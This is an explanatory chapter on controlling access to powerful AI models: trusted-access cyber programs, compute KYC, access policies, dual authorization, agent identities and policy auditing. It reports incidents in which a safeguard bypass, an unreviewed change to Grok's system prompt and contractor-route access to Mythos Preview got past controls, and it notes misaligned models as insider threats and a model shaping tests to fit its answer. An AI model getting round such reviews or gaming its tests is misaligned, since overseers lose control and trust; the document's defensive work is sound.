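OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly in April 2026 about how many defenders should get their strongest tools. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI argued that it is neither practical nor appropriate for a company to decide centrally who may defend themselves. It wanted objective criteria and automated checks, so small defenders could qualify as well as large ones. It also pointed out that attackers were already experimenting with existing models, which made delay risky.

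Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely. In June it added that it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Limiting access to a short list of users would let the defenders of the most important software repair it before then.

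How many outside users to admit depends largely on where the dangerous flaws are. If most are in shared software, a few well-chosen partners can protect nearly everyone, and there is little reason to risk admitting thousands more, but if most are mistakes in how each organization has set up its own systems, only broad access will reach them. Both kinds of flaw are common. The head start also helps only if users install the patches, and Anthropic reported in June that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

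Admitting only a few organizations can still give many people access. Anthropic later capped Red Team Access at 75 employees per organization. If each of Glasswing's roughly 200 partners gave that many employees access, about 15,000 people would have the model, as many as a program for "thousands" of verified individuals might admit. Their organizations would supervise them, but Anthropic would know less about each person than OpenAI knows about Mateo.

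The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic now takes applications for Mythos models and expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need such tools. OpenAI announced Red in August for both individuals and organizations, but now accepts applications only from organizations. OpenAI argued for clear, objective criteria, but it has publicly named only broad factors for judging applications, such as risk and the ability to strengthen cybersecurity. Anthropic began with a hand-picked list but now publishes more exact requirements than OpenAI does.

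### Refusals, regions and small defenders

An access program fails honest defenders when it turns them away, even if it admits no attackers. According to OpenAI's help page, Support cannot override a failed verification or give details about the checks behind it. Explaining a failure could show an impostor what to fix, but without an explanation, an honest applicant may not know whether the problem was a blurred photograph or a mismatched name. OpenAI could name the type of problem without revealing how it detected it.

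Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and publishes advice on providing stronger evidence. This helps honest applicants, but it also helps impostors, as repeated tries do in identity checks. If each try were independent and had a 2 percent chance of success, an impostor who applied every week would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁵²) of getting in within a year. That chance should be much lower if reviewers can see the earlier applications.

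Approved users also need a way to challenge blocked requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. Anthropic (2026) told a program user by email that its team will review a specific block if the user submits the details. It excludes some work, such as developing ransomware, whatever the user's status.

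A slow decision on access can do as much harm as a refusal. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. A company that applies on the day of a break-in will probably get its answer too late, so likely targets should apply before they need access. While Anthropic reviews an application for the higher tier, it grants the lower tier to applicants who qualify for it.

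An applicant's region can disqualify them before anyone reviews their evidence. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak everywhere and cannot approve accounts where it is unavailable. Export rules, or a lack of documents that OpenAI's vendor can verify, may justify some exclusions. But these exclusions hurt hospitals and utilities that did not cause those problems, while local criminals can use published models. The hospitals and utilities could plan more easily if OpenAI's Daybreak help pages listed the excluded regions and the reasons.

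Small defenders may also lack money or staff. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites infrastructure operators, nonprofits and volunteers who maintain open-source software to apply for subsidized access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces $35 million in credits for organizations that secure open-source projects.

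Small defenders can also get a model's results without direct access to it, as the differential access strategy suggests. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when users can direct a model themselves. In August it began running its Claude Security scanner on Mythos 5. A customer submits code and gets back a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar effort to put its models into products that defenders already buy.

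The approach removes most of the need to vet each customer. Some vetting is still needed because a list of flaws is useful to an attacker if the code belongs to someone else, and anyone can copy open-source code and submit it as their own. Anthropic also requires separate approval for each service or product that a security firm builds on its cyber program. It accepts services in which the firm's staff run the model and review the results, and defensive products that prevent customers from directing the model. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model freely.

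### Evidence on misuse and refusals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have published no figures on how many applicants they refuse or how many verified users misuse their access. OpenAI's completion rates measure how its models respond to requests, not who makes them. People outside the companies therefore cannot tell whether requiring proof of profession reduces misuse or how many honest people it excludes.

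Publicly known misuse does not settle whether vetting outside users prevents misuse. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* relays a New York Times report about users who hid their location and the purpose of their work. Anthropic does not know whether they meant to make a weapon, and the article does not describe them as members of a verified program. The group that accessed Mythos Preview in April did so through a contractor's environment, without Anthropic's approval.

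Even a clean record would be limited evidence. If a developer monitored 3,000 verified users for a year and found no misuse, the true yearly rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. This assumes the developer would have noticed every case. If developers published the number of applications, refusals, successful appeals and withdrawals of access for misuse in each tier, others could judge the programs and attackers would learn little.

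### Identifying people who rent computing power

A trusted access program cannot restrict what people do with models they train themselves. But training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which many developers rent from cloud providers. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require these providers to know their customers, as banks do.

Egan and Heim proposed that computing providers verify customers whose use of computing power passes a threshold, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government. Officials would adjust the threshold as technology changed, so that it covered the most advanced training and spared ordinary businesses. Egan and Heim argued that controlling rented computing is more precise than controlling chip sales, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time, while an exporter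 cannot easily recover a chip.

A customer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting the work. If the threshold were 5,000 chips, a company that wanted 8,000 could rent 4,000 through each of two subsidiaries. The provider would catch this only if it traced both subsidiaries to the same owner and added their use together. If the subsidiaries used different providers, someone would have to compare both providers' records. However, splitting a training run between distant data centers would also make the training slower and harder.

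The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024. It aimed to stop foreign customers from using US cloud services for cyberattacks, including by training large AI models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* explains that cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programs. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an AI policy database entry based on a March 2025 copy, lists the rule as not enacted. There is no clear public sign that the department has adopted it since.

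A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it should stop companies from using rented computing to get around limits on chip exports.

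To comply with the rule, a data center has to find out who ultimately owns its large customers, which is part of what Egan and Heim wanted. But the rule sorts customers by where their owners are based, so it would not cover an American company with malicious owners. It does not require data centers to verify everyone who rents enough chips to train a dangerous model.

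## Writing and enforcing the access policy

Once Northmere decides to trust Dana with a tier 3 job, it has to turn that decision into settings on its computers. An *access policy* is the set of rules for who may do what to which asset, and under what conditions. Software checks each request against these rules and allows or refuses it.

### From people to permissions

The simplest form of a policy is an *access matrix*, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1971. It has a row for each person and a column for each asset, and each cell lists what that person may do to that asset. Three rows of Northmere's matrix might look like this:

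| | Error logs | Filter settings | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, server operator | Read | Nothing | Nothing |
| Priya, safeguards engineer | Read | Propose a change | Nothing |
| Tomas, custodian | Nothing | Nothing | Request a copy |

With 1,200 people and 500 assets, the full matrix would have 600,000 cells, far too many to fill in by hand. *Role-based access control* attaches permissions to jobs instead. If Northmere defines 30 roles, it has to fill in 15,000 cells and then assign each person a role. Dana gets a server operator's permissions when she joins the team and loses all of them when she leaves.

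Roles become awkward when access also depends on circumstances. Suppose Northmere's server operators need different permissions for each combination of 20 projects and 3 sites, and contractors need different ones from employees. Northmere would need 120 roles for a single job. *Attribute-based access control* replaces them with a rule that software evaluates at every request. For example, a server operator may restart a server if it belongs to her project and site.

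Such a rule is short, but it fails if the records behind it are wrong or missing. It also makes listing everyone who could open a file harder, because the list changes whenever someone moves to another project. Northmere therefore uses roles for most work and adds attributes where a law or a particular danger calls for them.

### The June 12 directive

On June 12, 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic lacked data on users' nationality when the order arrived.

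Anthropic could have complied with the order and kept serving Americans if it had been able to restrict access by nationality. But the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Most users therefore had to wait until July 1 to get Fable 5 back. Anthropic was able to disable Fable and Mythos while keeping its less powerful models available, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

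Checking individual subscribers' passports would have solved only part of the problem, because many people reach a model through their employer's software, and the developer may see only the employer's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that companies may also have to control internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to a restricted model. A foreign employee could use the model through these tools or agents without signing in to it. Another law firm, Steptoe, points out that global firms might have to sort their staff by citizenship instead of role.

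On June 26 the government approved a list of US organizations to use Mythos 5, and their users were the first to regain access. Fortune (2026) put the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Anthropic presumably found this list easier to enforce because it already knew its Mythos customers, having chosen them one by one.

Collecting every user's nationality in case of another such order seems excessive. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and storing their passports would create a permanent risk, while the outage lasted less than three weeks. But the developer already checks the identities of staff and customers in restricted tiers, so it could record one more fact about them. That fact has to be the legal status that determines access, because a policy based only on passports could exclude permanent residents, who are allowed access under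 the deemed-export rule.

### Six rules and three requests

Northmere's policy for its most sensitive systems has six rules:

1. The system refuses any action that no rule allows.
2. Each role carries only the permissions that its daily work needs. Server operators may restart their own project's servers and read the error logs.
3. Only a custodian may ask to copy weights, and a second custodian must approve each copy.
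4. Nobody may approve their own request. Weakening a safeguard or changing a model's standing instructions requires approval from a second person, who must belong to the safeguards team.
5. Every permission has an end date. Extra permissions last at most eight hours, and all permissions end when the person's job or contract does.
6. In an emergency, one on-call engineer may shut a system down or disconnect it without approval, but may not copy weights or weaken a safeguard. The security team gets an alert at once and reviews the action the next working day.

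The first two rules apply least privilege, and the fourth applies *separation of duties*, which divides a dangerous task so that nobody can complete it alone.

Dana asks to restart a server that has stopped responding. The system allows it because the server belongs to her project. The crash interrupted a training run, so she also asks to open the checkpoint folder to see whether the last checkpoint saved properly. The system refuses because no rule lets server operators read checkpoints. Dana only needs to know whether the file is complete, so Northmere can give her a tool that reports this without letting her read the file.

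Tomas, a custodian, asks to copy a model to a second data center. His request lists the file, the destination and the reason. Another custodian, Ines, compares it with the week's plan and approves it. Tomas can now copy that file to that destination once, before the evening. If he misses that deadline, he has to ask again.

At 3 a.m. on Sunday, a new version of a filter starts to block nearly every answer, including those that a hospital relies on. The on-call engineer wants to turn the filter off. She may shut the model down alone, but she needs approval under rule 4 to run it unfiltered. She wakes Priya, who approves a return to Friday's version, and the hospital loses 40 minutes of service. Northmere should then change its rules so that an on-call engineer can, on her own, restore a filter that the safeguards team approved last week, since this adds little danger.

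Time limits help most with permissions that people seldom use. An engineer who needs an extra permission for two hours a week, but holds it permanently, exposes it to misuse for all 168 hours. If she held it for only those two hours, an attacker who hijacked her account at a random moment would find it active only 1.2 percent of the time. The attacker could still request a new grant in her name, so the system should require a touch of her security key for each request. Dangerous grants should also need a colleague's approval.

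### Changes to Grok's instructions

In 2025, xAI twice reported that someone had changed the *system prompt* of its chatbot, Grok, without approval. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Changing a few lines of it can alter millions of answers without any training or access to the model's weights.

In February, an employee added a line to Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users could read Grok's prompts, and xAI removed the line after some of them pointed it out.

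On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the change unauthorized and said that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. xAI therefore had a review process by May, but its systems could still put an unreviewed change into use. The company did not say whether the person used an administrator's override or found a gap in the software.

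Northmere could enforce its own review by having the live system accept only instructions digitally signed by both the author and a reviewer. Nobody would have permission to edit the live copy directly. An administrator who controlled the signature check could still turn it off, so changes to the check would need two people as well.

xAI promised additional checks, a monitoring team that would work around the clock, and public copies of its prompts. Babuschkin had argued in February that the open prompts showed the system working as it should. Publication does help, but users find a bad change only after it has gone live, and only if the published text matches what the model receives. In July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison noted that a line xAI blamed for antisemitic answers was missing from the published history, which staff updated by hand. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok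 Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator John Hickenlooper's office published that month, asked xAI which of the checks promised in May it had actually put in place.

### Dual authorization for weights and safeguards

Copying weights also calls for *dual authorization*, which means two authorized people must approve an action before it runs. Thiergart and colleagues let each company choose which actions need it, but emphasize those involving covered models or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian. Northmere's third rule is stricter and requires two custodians.

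The SL5 draft names two ways to enforce the rule, one of which is an approval workflow, where a server waits for two signatures before it carries out the command. This is easy to build, but whoever administers the server may be able to run the command without the signatures.

The other method, *split knowledge*, divides the decryption key so that no one holds all of it. Suppose the key is the number at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of four custodians holds one other point on the line. Any two custodians can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one custodian can't, because a line can run from a single point to any number on the axis. Real systems apply the same idea to very large numbers. Combining two parts recreates the whole key, so custodians should do this inside a hardware device that uses the key without releasing it.

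To see what the second approval adds, suppose each custodian has a 1 percent chance per year of becoming *compromised*, either by turning malicious or by losing control of an account. If Tomas makes the requests, Ines approves them, and their risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent.

Now suppose that Ines is busy and approves 30 percent of requests without reading them. A malicious request from Tomas's account succeeds if Ines is compromised, or if she is honest and doesn't look:

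0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.30) ≈ 0.0031, or about 0.3 percent

The second approval still removes about two-thirds of the original risk, but a careful one would remove 99 percent, so the remaining risk is about 30 times higher.

The size of the group matters too, because a thief has more people to target if any of Northmere's four custodians can make a request and any other can approve it. The second row below assumes that compromised custodians cooperate, and that a compromised custodian without an accomplice tries only once, because an honest colleague who read the request would report it.

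| Who can ask and approve | One person can act alone | Second person always checks | Second person approves 30 percent unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas asks, Ines approves | 1 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Any two of four custodians | 3.9 percent | 0.06 percent | 1.2 percent |

The custodians' risks are probably not independent. If Tomas and Ines use the same model of laptop, one flaw could expose both accounts. Even a 0.1 percent yearly chance of such an event would raise the careful figure from 0.01 to about 0.11 percent, so giving them different equipment could reduce the risk more than vetting either of them again. Collusion is another shared risk. NIST, whose text the draft reproduces, suggests rotating dual authorization duties to reduce it. Northmere could have software pick the approver at random. A dishonest custodian with one accomplice among three colleagues would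 then reach that accomplice only a third of the time.

Approvers also need to see exactly what will run. If Ines approved "maintenance on the weights server" and Tomas could then type any command he liked, her approval would barely limit what he could do. Thiergart and colleagues therefore prohibit interactive coding in the *Weight Enclaves*, the isolated systems that have direct access to covered models. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run there. This restriction would disrupt the daily work of researchers who like to try out code line by line.

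Turning off a safeguard such as a filter should require a second person's approval because it exposes the public, but turning one on should not, since the company can usually reverse any harm quickly. The draft lets each company decide whether to put safeguards on the list, but they should be on it for any model that its developer restricts because of what the model could do without them.

### Contractors and the Mythos Preview incident

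Rules that cover only a developer's own systems don't protect a model that people can reach through another company. Outsiders reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that they still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg reported the incident on April 21, 2026.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) locates the weakness in the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor that held access credentials. By that account, Anthropic did not check at the model itself that each user was someone it had approved, and apparently relied on the vendor to keep others out. This is an inference from press reports, since Anthropic said only that it was investigating and had seen no effect on its core systems.

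A credential that a whole vendor shares also makes it harder to respond to an intrusion. Anthropic could shut out the intruders by cancelling it, but every honest contractor who used it would lose access too. If each person had a separate credential, the company could cancel only the compromised one.

Northmere therefore issues accounts and security keys to its 200 contractors itself. An employee sponsors each contractor and confirms what the work requires, and each account expires on the date the contract ends. Under the SL5 draft, the company also logs everything that escorted vendors do in a Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues call for checks on fourth- and fifth-party suppliers, companies several contracts away from the developer. Few developers could check every supplier thoroughly, so it makes sense to start with suppliers whose staff can reach a restricted model.

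Northmere can't issue a security key to every employee of an outside customer, but it can require the customer to attach a separate code to each user's requests and keep a list of who has which code. If suspicious requests start arriving with one code, Northmere can block that code and ask the customer who was assigned it. A dishonest customer could give several people the same code, but heavy use at all hours would make the sharing fairly easy to notice.

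### When a job or contract ends

Northmere should remove permissions as carefully as it grants them. If 15 percent of its 1,200 people leave each year, it has 180 departures. If it closes their accounts an average of three days late, one or two former workers will have open accounts at any given time. Some of the people who leave will be angry, and some will be joining a competitor.

Managers may forget to report a departure, so the personnel system should close the account automatically at the recorded departure time. Closing an account may not end existing access. Even an AAL3 session can last 12 hours, so someone who signed in at 9 a.m. and left at noon might stay connected until evening. Northmere also has to end open sessions and cancel any keys the person created for programs. If the company is dismissing someone it distrusts, it should take these steps just before telling them.

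Changing jobs inside the company is easier to overlook, because the person still needs an account. When Dana moves to another team, the system should remove her server operator role on the day it grants the new one. If she has to finish old work, her former manager can give her a temporary permission with an end date. Thiergart and colleagues have staff sign their access agreements again whenever their sensitivity level changes, which is a convenient time to check that the old permissions are gone. Periodic access reviews can catch any old permissions that remain.

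Northmere also needs a way to suspend access without ending it. The SL5 draft provides for suspension when signs of risk emerge, and most people who show such signs are innocent. The system should save a suspended person's permissions so that the company can restore them within minutes of clearing her. Otherwise she might spend a week requesting each one again, and managers would hesitate to suspend anyone.

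### Shared accounts and software agents

Suppose eight engineers share an administrator account, and the log shows that the account disabled a filter at 2 a.m. Any of the eight could have done it, or someone else if one of them passed the password on. When one engineer leaves, the other seven have to learn a new password. Northmere avoids both problems by having each engineer sign in under her own name and then take on the administrator role for a limited time. The log records both the person and the role.

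Some old equipment accepts only one administrator password. Software can hold that password, sign in for an engineer after confirming her identity, and change the password afterward. The engineer never sees it, so she can't share it or keep it when she leaves.

Software agents create a similar problem. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, often by operating other programs. If Dana lets one work through her own account, it gets all her permissions, and the log records everything it does under her name. An investigator could not tell whether Dana restarted a server, told the agent to do so, or did not know it would.

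Northmere gives each agent its own identity, linked to the person it works for. The agent may do only what the task requires and that person is allowed to do. For example, Dana can restart 40 servers and read their logs. When she asks an agent to find out why server 12 keeps crashing, it may read that server's log and nothing else. If it concludes that a restart would help, it has to ask her. The record reads "agent 7, acting for Dana, read the log of server 12", followed by the time.

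When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the second should get no more permissions than the first, and the record should name both agents and Dana. Likewise, an assistant that serves the whole company should answer each question using only the files that the person asking is allowed to open, even if the assistant can search everything.

Agents shouldn't count as the second person in dual authorization. If Tomas could start one agent to request a copy of the weights and another to approve it, he would be acting alone. An agent could still help Ines by pointing out where a request differs from the week's plan, as long as she makes the decision.

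Agents that run every night without anyone starting them need a named owner. When the owner leaves, someone else must take over the agent, or the system should suspend it. Investigators then know whom to ask first, although the owner isn't necessarily to blame. The owner is responsible for the task they set, but if the agent did something they couldn't have foreseen, the team that built it or granted its permissions may bear more of the responsibility.

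Thiergart and colleagues go further for agents that do AI research, requiring experiments that a model writes and runs to stay in confined environments with limited privileges, outside the Weight Enclaves. They treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat, but leave specific defenses to later versions of the draft.

Tracing becomes harder when an agent from one company acts inside another company's systems. The second company must know whom the agent represents and how far that person's authority extends, but it can't look this up in its own personnel records. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (Reece, 2026), a work in progress circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes this problem without committing to a particular solution. Until companies agree on one, Northmere could give each outside agent its own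 account with narrow permissions and require the other company to name a responsible person.

### Delay, workarounds and lockout

If Northmere's staff make 60 requests a day for extra permissions and wait 20 minutes for each, they lose 20 hours a day, the working time of two and a half engineers. If 50 of those requests are routine and low-risk, software can grant them immediately and record them, which cuts the loss to about three hours. Approvers then have ten requests a day to review instead of 60, so they are more likely to read each one.

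When people have to wait for access too often, they find ways around the rules. They leave sessions open, borrow a colleague's login, or copy data to a folder with fewer restrictions. Some ask for a much broader role than they need so they won't have to ask again. Each workaround removes protection that the policy appears to provide. Northmere should punish someone who uses a workaround to hide a theft, but when half a team shares a login to finish its normal work, the better response is to fix the rule.

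Strict rules can do the most damage in emergencies. NIST advises organizations to weigh the risks of dual authorization when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. Suppose each custodian answers a call at night 80 percent of the time. If Northmere had only two custodians and needed both, it would fail to reach both in 36 percent of nighttime emergencies (1 − 0.8²). With four custodians, any two of whom are enough, the failure rate falls to 2.7 percent. By the earlier calculation, moving from two custodians to four raises the yearly risk of theft from 0.01 to 0.06 percent when approvers are careful. For most developers, the faster emergency response is worth that added risk.

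The sign-in system can also fail and lock out everyone who could repair it. Northmere keeps two emergency accounts that don't depend on it, with their security keys in separate safes. Opening either safe triggers an alarm. Staff test the keys twice a year because an untested account may not work in an emergency.

Which emergency powers one person should have depends on how much harm a refusal could do. At Northmere, refusing to copy the weights at 3 a.m. will rarely hurt anyone, so copying them should require a second custodian even in an emergency. At a hospital, refusing to show a doctor an unconscious patient's record could kill the patient. The hospital should let her open the record once she enters a reason, then alert the privacy office and ask her about it the next day. A few staff will abuse this to look up a neighbor or a celebrity, and the hospital has to catch them afterward.

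## Auditing permissions and their use

An organization has to audit four things separately: its access rules, who has access, whether those people were vetted, and how they use their access. For example, a hospital that lets doctors open any record in an emergency can catch the few who snoop only if someone later compares the log with the reasons the doctors entered. That comparison would not reveal a badly written rule, an account that a former doctor can still open, or a clerk whom nobody vetted.

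| Question | Evidence | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy forbid what it should? | The rules, and a list of things that must never happen | Test the rules, or prove that no forbidden request gets through |
| Do real permissions match the policy? | Accounts, groups and keys; staff and contractor records | Match every account to a person and a current job |
| Did people use their access properly? | Logs, approvals and work plans | Match each powerful action to a reason |
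| Did everyone pass the required vetting? | Position tiers, screening dates and decisions | Compare the date access began with the date the checks ended |

### Testing the rules

Faulty access rules compromise systems more often than broken encryption does, according to Hu, Kuhn and Yaga (2017), in *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models*, which NIST published as Special Publication 800-192. They describe four kinds of fault:

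- *Leakage* gives someone access that the policy should refuse, often because one role inherits permissions from another.
- *Blocking* refuses access that someone should have.
- *Conflict* occurs when one rule allows a request and another refuses it.
- *Cyclic inheritance* occurs when group A inherits from B, B from C, and C from A, so the software may never reach a decision.

An auditor starts by listing what must never happen, preferably before reading the access rules. Northmere's list bars anyone except a custodian from copying weights and bars everyone from approving their own requests. Software then checks whether the access rules would allow any of these actions.

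To find conflicts, it looks for a request that one rule allows and another forbids. Suppose one rule lets everyone on a project read its files, and another bars contractors from files about unreleased models. Both rules apply when a contractor on the project asks to read one of those files, so Northmere has to decide which rule takes precedence.

A coverage test shows whether the auditor's list of requirements covers every rule. The software reverses one rule at a time, turning "allow" into "refuse", and checks the requirements again. If they all still pass, none of them depended on that rule, and the auditor should add one that does. A separate *confinement* check looks for access that the rules grant beyond what the requirements were meant to allow.

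A requirement can also pass for the wrong reason. Suppose Northmere requires the system to grant a copy whenever two custodians approve it, but an error stops the second approval from ever registering. The checker finds no violation because the system never reaches a state with two approvals. Hu and colleagues would catch this by adding a requirement that it be possible for two approvals to register.

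Requests that narrowly break a rule make good tests. Suppose a rule lets operators restart servers only if they are on the right project and at the right site. The auditor tries a restart by an operator on the right project at the wrong site. If it succeeds and no other rule allows it, someone has left out the site condition or reversed it.

### Proving what a policy allows

Tests cover only the requests that someone tries. With 1,200 people, 500 assets and five possible actions, Northmere has 3 million combinations, before counting conditions such as time and location. Turning the policy into a logical formula lets an automated proof cover all of them.

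Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, does this with a tool called Zelkova. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, explain how it works. Each rule becomes a statement about who is asking, what they want to do and which file or other resource they want to do it to. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the rules that allow access, and D₁, D₂ and so on are the rules that deny it, the policy grants a request when:

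(A₁ or A₂ or …) and not (D₁ or D₂ or …)

The auditor writes a second policy, L, that marks the outer limit of acceptable access. A program called a solver then looks for a request that the real policy grants and L does not. If it finds one, the auditor has an example of the fault. If it proves that none exists, the real policy stays within the limit.

Backes and colleagues give the example of a university course whose policy lets everyone read the course files but denies students the exam answers. This sensible-looking policy also lets anyone who is not a student read the answers and lets students read other files, such as the class roster. Zelkova compares the course policy with a stricter one and shows that the course policy allows more. Such comparisons could in theory take impractically long, but 99 percent of real queries took less than 160 milliseconds.

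Checking one policy at a time can miss access that arises from several policies together. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a storage area whose policy grants access to another company's account without naming any of its users. That company's administrator then gives one of its users permission to read the files. A tool that checks only the storage policy would report that this user has no access, but AWS lets the user read the files. An AI developer that shares files with a contractor's account in this way lets the contractor decide who can read them.

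Barnett and colleagues built a tool that follows such delegation. A proof about a model of the software is useful only if the software behaves like the model, so they compared the two on about 1,500 test cases. The results matched every time, although the tests exposed two cases that Amazon's published documentation had not fully covered. One of Amazon's security teams uses the tool to list everyone who can reach highly sensitive customer data, such as payment and health records.

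AWS (2025) gave customers a similar check that runs daily and lists every user and role in their organization with access to the resources they select. At launch it covered one file-storage service and two database services, so it would miss a checkpoint on a research server's own disk. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* notes that the analyzer does not report access by Amazon's own services. If the analyzer can't determine whether a rule gives an outsider access, it reports that the rule does, which is the safer error if someone has time to read the extra warnings.

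Smaller companies can use this method too. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, describe how Stedi, a software company, built its own checker to show that staff accounts could not reach customer data. Proof also helps when an AI model drafts the rules. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system that fixes the limits a policy will be tested against before the model writes it, so the model can't shape the test to fit its answer.

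### Why some questions have no general answer

Zelkova checks what a policy allows today. An auditor may also want to know whether any series of permitted changes to groups, accounts and permissions could give Dana access to the weights. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every access system.

They started with an access matrix like Northmere's and added commands that change it. A command checks whether certain permissions are present and then adds or removes permissions, or creates or deletes users and files. For example, the owner of a file can give a colleague permission to read it. The starting matrix is *safe* for a permission if no series of commands can put that permission in a cell that lacked it. The auditor should leave out trusted people who could grant the permission, because otherwise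 the matrix will be unsafe simply because they could grant it.

The proof relies on the Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine:

1. Each square of the tape becomes a user, who "owns" the user for the next square. This keeps the squares in order.
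2. The symbol on a square becomes a permission that its user holds over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another such permission, held by the user for the square that the machine is reading.
4. Each move of the machine becomes a command that changes these permissions. When the machine needs more tape, the command creates a new user.

The permission that represents the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could always decide safety could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no procedure can do.

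Despite this result, a particular system can still be proved safe. Harrison and colleagues found a procedure for systems in which each command makes only one change, but such systems are too limited for practical use. For example, a command could not both create a file and make someone its owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof of how hard this one-change case is, but the error does not affect the main theorem. If commands cannot create users or files, safety can also be decided, but the computation may take very long. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, other researchers described a system in the same year as the Harrison result whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size.

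Modern policy languages avoid the problem by narrowing the question to be analyzed and limiting the rules that can be written. Zelkova analyzes a fixed policy, written in a language with no loops and no commands that create users. *Cedar* (2024) describes a policy language restricted so that the analysis always produces an answer, misses no forbidden request and raises no false alarm.

The proof holds only until someone changes the rules, so Northmere should repeat it before each change takes effect. It should also list everyone who can edit the policy, add people to groups or change the job records that the rules rely on, because any of them may be able to give themselves access that the proof had ruled out.

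### Comparing accounts with people

An *entitlement* is a permission that an account holds. Even if Northmere's rules are perfect, someone may have put the wrong person in a role or left an old account open. In an *access review*, reviewers look for these mistakes by checking each entitlement against the policy and the holder's current job.

Northmere's personnel and contract records list 1,200 current people, but its sign-in system has 1,290 accounts. Matching the two lists leaves 90 accounts to explain:

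| Accounts without a current person | Number | What Northmere does |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and agents with a named owner | 70 | Asks the owner whether they are still needed |
| Programs and agents without one | 9 | Finds an owner or suspends them |
| People who have left | 6 | Closes the accounts and checks what they did since the departure |
| Shared accounts | 3 | Replaces them with personal sign-ins |
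| Emergency accounts | 2 | Confirms that the safes are sealed |

The contractor list needs a separate check, because a supplier may move someone to other work without telling Northmere. The auditor asks each supplier who is still assigned and compares the answer with the sponsor's.

A monthly review would be far too slow for a hostile dismissal. Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps* describes how the government contractor Opexus called a meeting to dismiss brothers who worked there. Minutes into it, one of them used his still-active access to delete an estimated 33 to 96 federal databases. He also allegedly copied about 1,800 files to a USB drive. For dismissals, the auditor should check that each account was closed before the meeting began, since closing it later the same day may be too late.

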